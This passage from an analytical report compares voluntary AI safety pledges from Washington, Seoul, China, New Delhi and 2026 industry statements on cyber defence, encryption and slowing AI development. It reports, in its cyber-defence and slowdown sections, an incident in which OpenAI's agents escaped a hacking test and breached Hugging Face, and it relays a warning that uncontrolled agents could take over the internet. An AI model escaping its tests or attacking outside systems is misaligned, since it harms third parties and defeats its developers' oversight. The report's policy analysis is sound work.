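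The companies kept some discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in AGORA's copy of the text. One use applies to assessing risks before and during training. The other three soften the role of outsiders in external evaluations, government input on thresholds and the sharing of confidential information with governments. If the companies were resisting anything in this text, it was probably supervision more than the idea of thresholds.

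A third source was the White House list. One paragraph of the Seoul text lists all eight of the White House promises in their original order. The White House had secured these commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Ten months later, all sixteen Seoul signatories affirmed them as "current best practices". The conveners also dropped all mention of bias and discrimination, which come up repeatedly in the 2023 text. They narrowed red-teaming, which had covered societal risks as well as national security, to "severe and novel threats".

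### China, December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed six commitments. The convener was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which takes guidance from China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded from the similar promises and sometimes identical language that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. Yet the English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) differs from its model in several ways:

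| Subject | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a leader for safety and set up specialised teams |
| Testing | Assess severe risks, including before deployment | Red-team before each release or update; check reliability in fields such as health, finance and law |
| Risk limits | Set thresholds, explain them and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
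| If a model exceeds the limit | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards fail | No stated response |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure; prepare for incidents |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| AI-generated content | Help users recognise it | Not mentioned |
| Transparency | Report publicly on how the company keeps the commitments, with more detail for governments | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
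| Research | Societal risks of frontier models | Bias and loss of control, including in AI agents and robots |
| Deadline | French summit, February 2025 | None |

The Chinese text covers ordinary security in more detail than the Seoul text. Signatories promise to encrypt the data their systems handle, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and respond to attempts to corrupt training data. However, the Chinese text omits the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Chinese signatories have to define a baseline but don't have to explain how they chose it or what they will do when a model crosses it.

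Singer suggests that the lack of firm limits has more to do with the government than with the companies. After a crackdown on technology firms during the COVID years, Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and firm limits might have looked like overregulation. The line on open-source models also fits national priorities, since Chinese developers were especially competitive in them. The text may lack a promise on AI-generated content because China had already regulated deepfakes, so a voluntary promise would have added little.

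Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both texts. Zhipu accepted the Seoul promise in May 2024, seven months before it signed the Chinese pledge, and MiniMax and 01.AI accepted it in February 2025, about six weeks after signing the Chinese pledge. All three were evidently willing to promise to halt a model they couldn't make safe, so reluctance on their part doesn't explain why the Chinese text lacks that promise. Either the convener didn't want it or some of the other fourteen signatories objected. The convener seems the more likely explanation, because Chinese industry bodies work closely with the state, but nobody has published the negotiations.

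Government interest in the subject also predated the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The alliance had already issued voluntary recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which according to Singer laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company signing in December 2024 could reasonably have seen the commitments as an early draft of regulation.

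Even so, American companies' practices reached the Chinese signatories through the convener. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, asked the signatories to describe by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that the academy referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. The academy was thus using these frameworks as examples, although the pledge had left out their central feature.

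### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government published its priorities before the summit. A background paper from its Press Information Bureau described AI as a tool for democratising technology and ensuring "access, inclusion, and equity at scale". The countries' summit declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) lists developing human capital and widening access first among its seven pillars. The companies' two commitments closely match these two pillars, since the usage data would inform policy on skills and education, and the language testing would widen access.

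The summits' agenda was already widening before India hosted. The series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with existential risk, and the Paris summit of 2025 added public interest and sustainability. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that by New Delhi the emphasis had shifted decisively to the spread of AI and to development. India chose jobs and languages from the many subjects this wider agenda could include.

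Existing practice explains the form of the commitments better than it explains their subjects. The signatories promised to publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomised usage data" (quoted in The Indian Express, *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, 2026). Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were already doing this. Anthropic had been publishing anonymised statistics on the kinds of work people used its models for since early 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use later that year.

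The language commitment also suited the companies' business, because a company that wants Indian customers has to test its models in their languages even if the government doesn't ask it to. According to The Asia Group, in the same weeks Anthropic opened its first Indian office and announced locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, the Canadian developer Cohere launched models covering more than 70 languages, and the Indian start-up Sarvam released models for 22 Indian languages.

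The companies also kept control of the details, agreeing to evaluate a "subset" of languages with tools, benchmarks and AI systems of their own choosing. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) described the framework as an attempt to move companies from broad pledges to measurable outcomes. That is fair for the usage data, but a company could meet the language commitment by testing one model in two languages with its own benchmark. The commitment did lead the OECD to add a checkbox for multilingual evaluation, with a note quoting the New Delhi text, to its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form on which companies describe their safety practices.

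### How specific are the four texts?

The table applies the five-point test (action, systems, date, proof and trigger) to the most specific promise in each text and to one of the vaguer ones.

| Pledge | Most specific promise | Score | A vaguer promise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Publish a report on each significant new model within scope | 3 | Empower trust and safety teams | 1 |
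| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework by the French summit | 4 | Prioritise research on societal risks | 1 |
| China's AI Safety Commitments | Describe each model's abilities, limits and risks in public documents | 3 | Innovate in AI systems that serve good ends | 0 |
| New Delhi commitments | Publish usage statistics by the next summit | 3 | Evaluate models in a choice of languages | 1 |

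The White House and Chinese promises in the second column get points for the action, the systems and the proof. The White House promise gets no point for a trigger, because a release is something the company plans, not a warning sign. The New Delhi promise on usage statistics gets points for the action, the date and the proof, but companies can choose which products the data come from.

The July and September versions of the White House promise score the same, because the test doesn't count how many models a text covers.

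All four of the top promises are to publish something. Publishing takes relatively little effort for a company that already has the information, and a convener can easily confirm that it has happened. The two dates in the table, which are the only deadlines in these four texts, are both dates of summits. A host needs results to show, and the next meeting provides a deadline that no company has to propose. The White House announced no follow-up meeting in 2023, and its text has no date. Companies can also set dates without a government, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their encryption statement.

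### Setting the agenda or recording what companies do

The six American companies that signed commitments in Washington, Seoul and New Delhi provide the best evidence that the convening governments choose the subjects. Within three years, the companies made promises about bias and watermarks in Washington, thresholds for catastrophic risk in Seoul, and employment data and languages in New Delhi. Their own safety policies did not shift in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had frameworks for severe risks in February 2026, so all three could have made commitments about those risks in New Delhi.

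In each text, the promised actions that an outsider can check mostly resemble something that at least one leading company was already doing. None of the conveners got the companies to accept a threshold chosen by a government, or a test that no developer had tried. They influenced the actions mainly by spreading the leading companies' practices to other companies and by adding dates.

Some wording comes from earlier pledges rather than from the current convener or the companies. The White House asked for AI that addresses "society's greatest challenges". In Seoul these became the world's greatest challenges, and in the Chinese text they are the most pressing challenges faced by society. Officials drafting a pledge under time pressure will naturally start from the previous one, and signatories have little reason to object to a sentence that they or their competitors have already accepted.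 Inherited wording is therefore weak evidence of what anyone wanted when the new pledge was written.

The choice of subjects is only limited evidence of the convening government's influence. The government may have left a subject out because companies privately refused it, in which case the text would show only the government's preferences among the remaining subjects. It may also have chosen a subject because voters and newspapers were worried about it. The White House convened seven companies eight months after the launch of ChatGPT, when politicians across the world were asking what to do about AI, and a different government might have drawn up much the same list of subjects.

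## Does public attention to a risk decide which risks a pledge covers?

If public attention at the time decides which risks a joint pledge covers, companies should sign pledges soon after alarming events, and the pledges should omit risks that nobody is talking about.

### Measuring attention

Researchers usually measure salience by counting news stories, polling the public, or counting the bills and hearings that legislators devote to an issue, and these measures can disagree. For decades Gallup has asked Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. If 70% of people said they were worried about AI and jobs when a pollster raised the subject, but only 1% mentioned AI in answer to Gallup's question, concern would be widespread but salience low. News counts react faster than polls but depend on the researcher's search terms. Bills are closest to what companies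 fear, although legislators introduce many that they never expect to pass.

Public attention to a risk could influence what companies pledge in several ways. In the pre-emption model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies have to volunteer more safety measures to head off a law when campaigning for it becomes easier. A front-page scandal can make campaigning much easier. Signing a pledge also earns more goodwill when people are already thinking about the issue. Officials who face questions about a risk need something to announce, so they are more likely to call the companies in.

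### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about the American environmental movement. In his account, experts know about a problem for years before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are at first confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm drops as they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news. The problem then gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

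Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting many other people or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to stay in the news. Many harms from AI fit that description.

If pledges follow Downs's issue-attention cycle, companies are likely to sign them in the weeks or months after a shock, while the public is alarmed and nobody has worked out the cost. They are then likely to lose interest as coverage moves on. Downs added that organisations and programmes founded during the alarm usually outlast it. On that reasoning, a pledge that creates an auditor or a fund is more likely to last than one that contains only promises.

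The pledges do cluster in time. None of the eight listed earlier falls in the nearly fourteen months between late December 2024 and February 2026, but three fall within the 100 days from 27 August to 5 December 2026. Public alarm may explain this, but so may the models' capabilities. A model that can break into computers may cause incidents, frighten the public and worry its developer at the same time, and the developer might then sign a pledge even if newspapers ignored the subject.

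### Fake voices before the 2024 elections

Around Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording circulated in which a leading candidate seemed to say he would rig the vote. In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Technology companies announced their accord in Munich on 16 February, less than four weeks after that primary, and OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) cited both recordings when it reported the news.

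The pledge's definition of the problem closely matches the two incidents. The companies at the Munich Security Conference pledged to address convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that misinform voters about when, where and how to vote. They left out AI-written text, although a chatbot can also give someone the wrong polling date. They also left out models intended for research or mainly for business customers, and ordinary editing tricks, which they acknowledged could serve the same purposes.

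The eight steps the companies promised are much looser than the definition. They include "seeking to" detect deceptive content on the companies' platforms and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels to realistic AI-generated material, "as appropriate". One step resembles a trigger, since it applies after a platform detects a fake. But the platform only has to seek to "appropriately address" the fake, which might mean removing it, labelling it or publishing a policy about it.

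The firmest step in the accord is to assess the models within its scope for the risk of election deception. This step scores three on the five-point test because it names an action and the systems and, like the other seven steps, runs "through 2024", which counts as a date. That date came from the political calendar. The signatories observed that more than 40 countries, with over four billion people, would vote that year. Public attention to elections follows a known schedule, so the companies could limit their promise to the period when they expected people to care about it.

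### Sexual images made with AI

In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and the White House said it was alarmed. Vice President Harris had already spoken about such images in London, before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. On 23 May 2024, Klein and Prabhakar (2024), who directed the White House offices for gender policy and for science and technology, published a call to action asking companies to respond to the problem.

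They asked payment companies to cut off sites that trade in such images. They wanted app stores and cloud providers to restrict apps marketed for making them, and makers of phone software to add protections against sharing images without consent. Platforms could also join services that help victims get images removed.

Sixteen weeks later, the AI developers responded with promises about something else. The White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI would:

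- source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse;
- use feedback and repeated stress tests to stop their models from producing abusive images;
- remove nude images from training data, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

Common Crawl, which gathers web pages that developers use for training, made only the promise about sourcing data. Google and Meta made none of the three promises, although the announcement lists measures both took on their own platforms. The request to payment companies had a more direct result, because Cash App and Square agreed to curb payments to companies that produce, solicit or publish such images.

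The emphasis on training data probably came from specialists. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in a large public dataset for training image generators. In April 2024, the child-protection group Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human published principles on preventing the abuse of children with AI. The promises on sourcing data and on stress tests repeat two of these principles almost word for word and extend them to images of adults. Public alarm helps explain why the White House wanted a pledge on this subject, but it doesn't explain what the developers promised.

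Public attention doesn't explain the date either. The White House timed the announcement to the thirtieth anniversary of the Violence Against Women Act, according to The 19th (2024), a news organisation that covers gender and politics. In the same report, Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, observed that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which others judge them. The promise to remove nude images from training data illustrates her point. It scores two, one point for the action and one for the systems, but each company decides when removal is appropriate, and outsiders can't inspect most training data to check whether the images are gone.

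### A letter about cyberattacks

Attention to AI-enabled hacking was already high in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In June, intelligence agencies had warned governments and businesses to prepare within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The breach gave critics a concrete example. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) describes wider concern about models that had escaped test environments and breached several organisations.

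On 26 August, OpenAI published a report saying it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It published the open letter on cyber defence the next day.

The letter's subject fits the salience explanation, but its requests don't fit the event. In the July breach, a developer lost control of its own agents, which attacked another company. A direct response might have covered how developers isolate their tests, how quickly they shut down agents that get out, and whom they then notify. The letter OpenAI published covers none of these and doesn't mention Hugging Face. It treats AI-enabled attacks as a danger for hospitals, water companies, governments and software makers to defend against, with help from AI developers. The request most relevant to the breach is that frontier companies make agents' identities "traceable and accountable" and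 share their best practices in monitoring. A clause on models that hack systems first appeared a month later, in the White House's accord.

The letter also promotes its authors' products, since one of its main recommendations is to give more defenders AI with hacking skills. That recommendation may well be sound, because defenders can use the same skills to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. But it allowed OpenAI to follow an embarrassing report with a call for wider use of its technology.

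The letter was a response to the news, and it also generated news coverage. On the day of its release, Axios led its coverage with the signatories' warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Counting that week's news stories to measure public attention would therefore partly measure the effect of the pledge. Stories from the weeks before an announcement are better evidence that attention came first.

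### The encryption statement

OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the weaknesses in encryption well before the public did. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The more serious findings stayed private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

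On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said he was fairly surprised to see such a warning from the agency (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their statement. In the version Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027" and will finish critical systems earlier.

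The companies had known about the weaknesses for months and had consulted the government, so the three days between the public alarm and their response may show only when they felt free to speak. They also had a selfish reason to hurry, because their own systems depended on encryption they had learned to distrust. If the public had never heard of the problem, they might have chosen the same date for the migration, but they would have had no reason to announce it.

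Existing government deadlines don't explain the date either. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. An executive order had also moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The January rule may have put some pressure on companies that sell to those buyers, but it covers only new purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to convert the systems they already run, years before the 2030 federal deadline.

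The most contentious question that week was whether the research should stop. The NSA had asked both companies to suspend it, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei also reports a request for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

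Despite pressure for a pause, OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce one. They argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They may have agreed to more in private.

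### Prominent risks without promises, and obscure ones with them

Looking for an alarming event before each pledge exaggerates the influence of public attention, because the AI industry is in the news so much that it nearly always has a recent scandal. A fairer test is to start with risks that attracted attention and check whether a pledge followed.

Job losses are the clearest case in which public attention did not lead to a matching pledge. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 64% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. Although respondents were answering a direct question, the subject was also in the news. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made headlines by warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. No joint pledge on jobs followed until New Delhi, nine months later, where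 the companies promised to publish data on how people use AI. They did not promise to slow the sale of products that replace workers, warn of likely layoffs or pay for retraining.

Cost is a better explanation for why safety pledges leave out employment than the possibility that governments regard it as economic policy. The 2023 White House commitments did not keep strictly to that boundary, since the companies also agreed to support training that would help workers benefit from AI. Much of the commercial value of AI lies in doing work that people now do, so a serious promise to protect jobs would limit the companies' main product, while publishing usage statistics would not. Public attention may be enough to get a subject into a pledge when companies can offer something inexpensive, but much less effective when the obvious remedy is expensive. In Downs's cycle, enthusiasm likewise fades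 when people discover what a solution costs.

By contrast, few members of the public could have said what model weights were in July 2023, yet the White House obtained a promise to protect them, and the Seoul signatories repeated it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online in March 2023, and two US senators wrote to the company about it that June. The leak would barely show up in a count of newspaper stories, but officials who worried about theft by foreign governments had reason to notice it. The companies also had commercial reasons to agree.

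Expanding the salience explanation to include officials' attention as well as the public's would add little to saying that the convener decides the subject, since conveners presumably always pay attention to the subjects they choose. The expanded explanation would, however, fit the promise on weights, as well as the encryption statement, which followed months of concern inside the NSA.

### Attention and specificity

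Public attention predicts the subject of a pledge better than it predicts how precise the promises will be. The table shows the firmest promise in each of the four cases and a related statement on encryption that eight companies issued on 2 December.

| Text | Time since the main event | Firmest promise about the signatories' own conduct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich accord | Less than 4 weeks after the New Hampshire primary | Assess models for the risk of election deception through 2024 | 3 |
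| Image-based abuse commitments | 16 weeks after the White House's request | Remove nude images from training data, when appropriate | 2 |
| Cyber-defence letter | 1 to 2 months after the Hugging Face breach | Provide defenders with model access, funding and training | 1 |
| Eight-company encryption statement | Same day as the NSA's warning | Support organisations and governments in changing their encryption | 0 |
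| Anthropic and OpenAI statement | 3 days after the NSA's warning | Move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027 | 3 |

The fastest response has the lowest precision score, so speed did not guarantee precision. A promise can also be precise without a scandal to prompt it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework scores four, higher than anything in the table, although few people outside the industry had heard of such documents.

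The cyber-defence letter and the encryption statement from Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to fears about computer security, but they assign the work to different people. The letter mostly gives instructions to others. It suggests that cybersecurity companies measure their progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks, but it proposes no such measure for AI developers. A signatory could fully support the letter without changing anything in its own business. In the encryption statement, OpenAI and Anthropic also urge everyone to follow the NSA's advice, but they say what they will do themselves and by when.

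The two encryption statements are a closer comparison because they covered the same subject, public attention was high on both days, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. On 2 December, they joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in saying that they "strongly support the guidance issued by the US government" (News, *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption*, 2026). The eight companies urged others to migrate to post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible" but set no deadlines for their own products and services (International Business Times UK, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*, 2026), though two of them gave a date three days later.

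Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the other six signatories, also gave dates. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced separately that the company was moving the end of its migration from 2029 to 2027, with most critical systems done by the end of March, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The March date is more exact than anything in either joint statement. At least three of the eight companies were therefore willing to name a date that week, but the text that all eight signed had none.

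The promises in the Anthropic and OpenAI statement differ in precision, even though the same two companies made them on the same day about the same alarm. The companies also say that they are increasing safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption, but they give no date or measure for this. They can plan and finish the move to new encryption with their own engineers, whereas nobody knows how to show that a model will never help an attacker.

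## What happens to the text when the signatories disagree?

Some of the eight companies that backed the NSA's advice on encryption had their own dates, so they may have left dates out of the joint text to suit the most reluctant signatory. If that is right, disagreement makes a pledge vaguer. Political scientists have found nearly the opposite in coalition governments, where parties that are about to govern together write most about the issues that divide them.

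The 2026 accord is a good case for comparing the two predictions because, two weeks before signing it, the companies' leaders argued in public about whether to slow AI development.

### Why coalition parties write about their disputes

A coalition agreement is the written policy deal that political parties make when they form a government together. Like most joint pledges, it isn't legally binding. Parties still spend weeks or months negotiating one, partly because each will control only some of the ministries. A minister can use her department to pursue her own party's policy instead of the agreed one, which researchers call ministerial drift.

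Suppose a green party and a business party form a government, and the business party gets the transport ministry. If their agreement promises only "modern transport", the minister can approve new motorways for years without breaking it. If it lists the motorways the government will build, the greens can point to a breach as soon as the minister approves one that isn't listed. The greens therefore want detail on motorways, but they don't need it on railways if both parties want more of them.

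Klüver and Bäck (2019), in *Coalition Agreements, Issue Attention, and Cabinet Governance*, tested this reasoning on 224 agreements that 181 parties negotiated in 24 European countries between 1945 and 2015. They measured how much attention each agreement gave to each policy issue, and found that parties wrote more about the issues that divided them. According to a Lund University summary, this was especially so when several of the partners cared about similar issues. Klüver, Bäck and Krauss (2023), in *Coalition Agreements as Control Devices*, argue for a stricter condition, that parties negotiate about an issue only when they disagree on it and it is important to all of them, because a party that doesn't care can let its partner decide.

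A written agreement also seems to substitute for direct control. *Cabinet Formation and Coalition Governance* (Klüver and Krauss, 2022) compared 218 cabinets and found that parties wrote less comprehensive agreements when they had obtained the ministries they wanted. Elections matter too, because voters can read the published text. *Explaining variation in coalition agreements* (Eichorst, 2013) reports that partners with few differences tend to include low-salience issues, while more divided partners include prominent ones.

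Coalition agreements appear to affect what governments do. *Coalition agreements and governments' policy-making productivity* uses more than 1,000 reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD to track reforms in 11 countries from 1978 to 2017. Cabinets with more ideological conflict produced fewer reforms, but a coalition agreement weakened this effect. Agreements helped most in cabinets that would lose their majority if any one party left. They helped less in cabinets that could lose a party and keep their majority, or that had no majority. A plausible reason is that a party can more easily insist on the agreed terms when the government would lose its majority without that party.

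A coalition could, however, write three pages about immigration without committing itself to anything an outsider could check. The research therefore predicts that AI companies will write at length about their disputes. Only the reasoning behind it, that partners want to be able to recognise a breach, implies that they will also write precisely.

### Why a wide membership may weaken a text

The opposite prediction has a long history in the study of treaties, where many scholars have assumed that an agreement with more members must demand less of each. Suppose six companies are negotiating how strict their outside audits should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The most that each will accept is 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If one rule has to apply to every signatory, the choice of members decides how strict it can be:

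| Companies that sign | Strictest rule they all accept | Strictness summed over the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | 12 |
| Five, without the company at 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Four, without the companies at 2 and 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Three | 7 | 21 |
| Two | 8 | 16 |
| One | 9 | 9 |

A convener can get the most auditing by leaving out the two most reluctant companies, but including the whole industry means accepting an auditing level of 2.

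Leaving companies out works less well if the others' limits depend on who else signs. A company may accept strict audits only if its competitors face them too. If each of the four more willing companies lowers its limit by 4 when the two reluctant ones stay outside, their limits become 2, 3, 4 and 5. The four can then agree only on 2, and the total falls to 8, so the convener would have done better to keep all six. Assuming that limits depend on who else signs seems more realistic in a race, where careful companies fear losing customers to careless ones.

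Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenged the assumption behind the table by showing that the trade-off follows from requiring all members to set their policies at an identical level. In his model of bargaining between states, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems when members can adopt different levels. If each of the six companies could sign up to its own limit, all six would sign and the total would be 35, which is better than any row of the table.

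The Seoul commitments come close to this arrangement. Each signatory sets its own risk thresholds, which may be why twenty companies accepted a text with both a deadline and a promise to halt a dangerous model. But a company that wanted to commit to little still does little, and outsiders have to read twenty safety frameworks to identify those companies.

Other researchers doubt that one trade-off can describe all agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that an agreement's depth has several dimensions, of which specificity is only one. A pledge might therefore be precise about reporting and loose about everything else. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects a large group's first trade agreement,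 when its members' preferences differ most, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. The 2026 accord partly fits that pattern, since its signatories accepted dates only in December.

### The argument over slowing down

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

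Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

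He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they had. Calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense to him, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models show many of the problems researchers need to study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

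His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
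3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The second step might need waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

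Several rivals backed Amodei the same day, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported. OpenAI had already unilaterally paused training on its newest model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

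Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed on 15 September, arguing that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to be careful (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said customers would avoid AI agents that ignored their instructions, and a company whose models caused harm could expect to pay for it. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve its security, and Zuckerberg pointed out that it had not asked other companies to delay theirs first.

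His argument is strongest where a model's failures hurt the developer's paying customers, and weaker where they hurt outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose losses don't directly put those customers off. Liability covers some of the harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability can also come late. A few weeks earlier, Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits claiming that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. That is a large incentive for any company, but it came long after those products had reached their users.

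Zuckerberg and Amodei were closer on outside evaluators than the headlines suggested. Zuckerberg called them "industry best practice" and wanted more of them and a wider variety, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. But he did not offer Amodei's terms of access and saw no need for companies to act together.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown and had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, so it had an obvious commercial reason to object. Four of the six companies that would soon sign the accord therefore had prominent leaders who favoured a slower pace, while the chief executives of the other two did not. Google,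 OpenAI and Anthropic were also exploring plans for a standards body of their own, similar to the smaller club that the worked example suggests, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### How an opponent of coordination drafted the accord

Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the joint text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the accord. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. As NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) retells it, Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the major companies could accept before their next meeting with President Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang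 helped persuade them.

Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that five anonymous sources familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

The joint text opens with Zuckerberg's side of the argument, although Amodei also signed it. In his post of 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. Two weeks later, the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

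The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
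2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might make sense to make these steps law "over time", and said they were committed to them whether or not the law required it.

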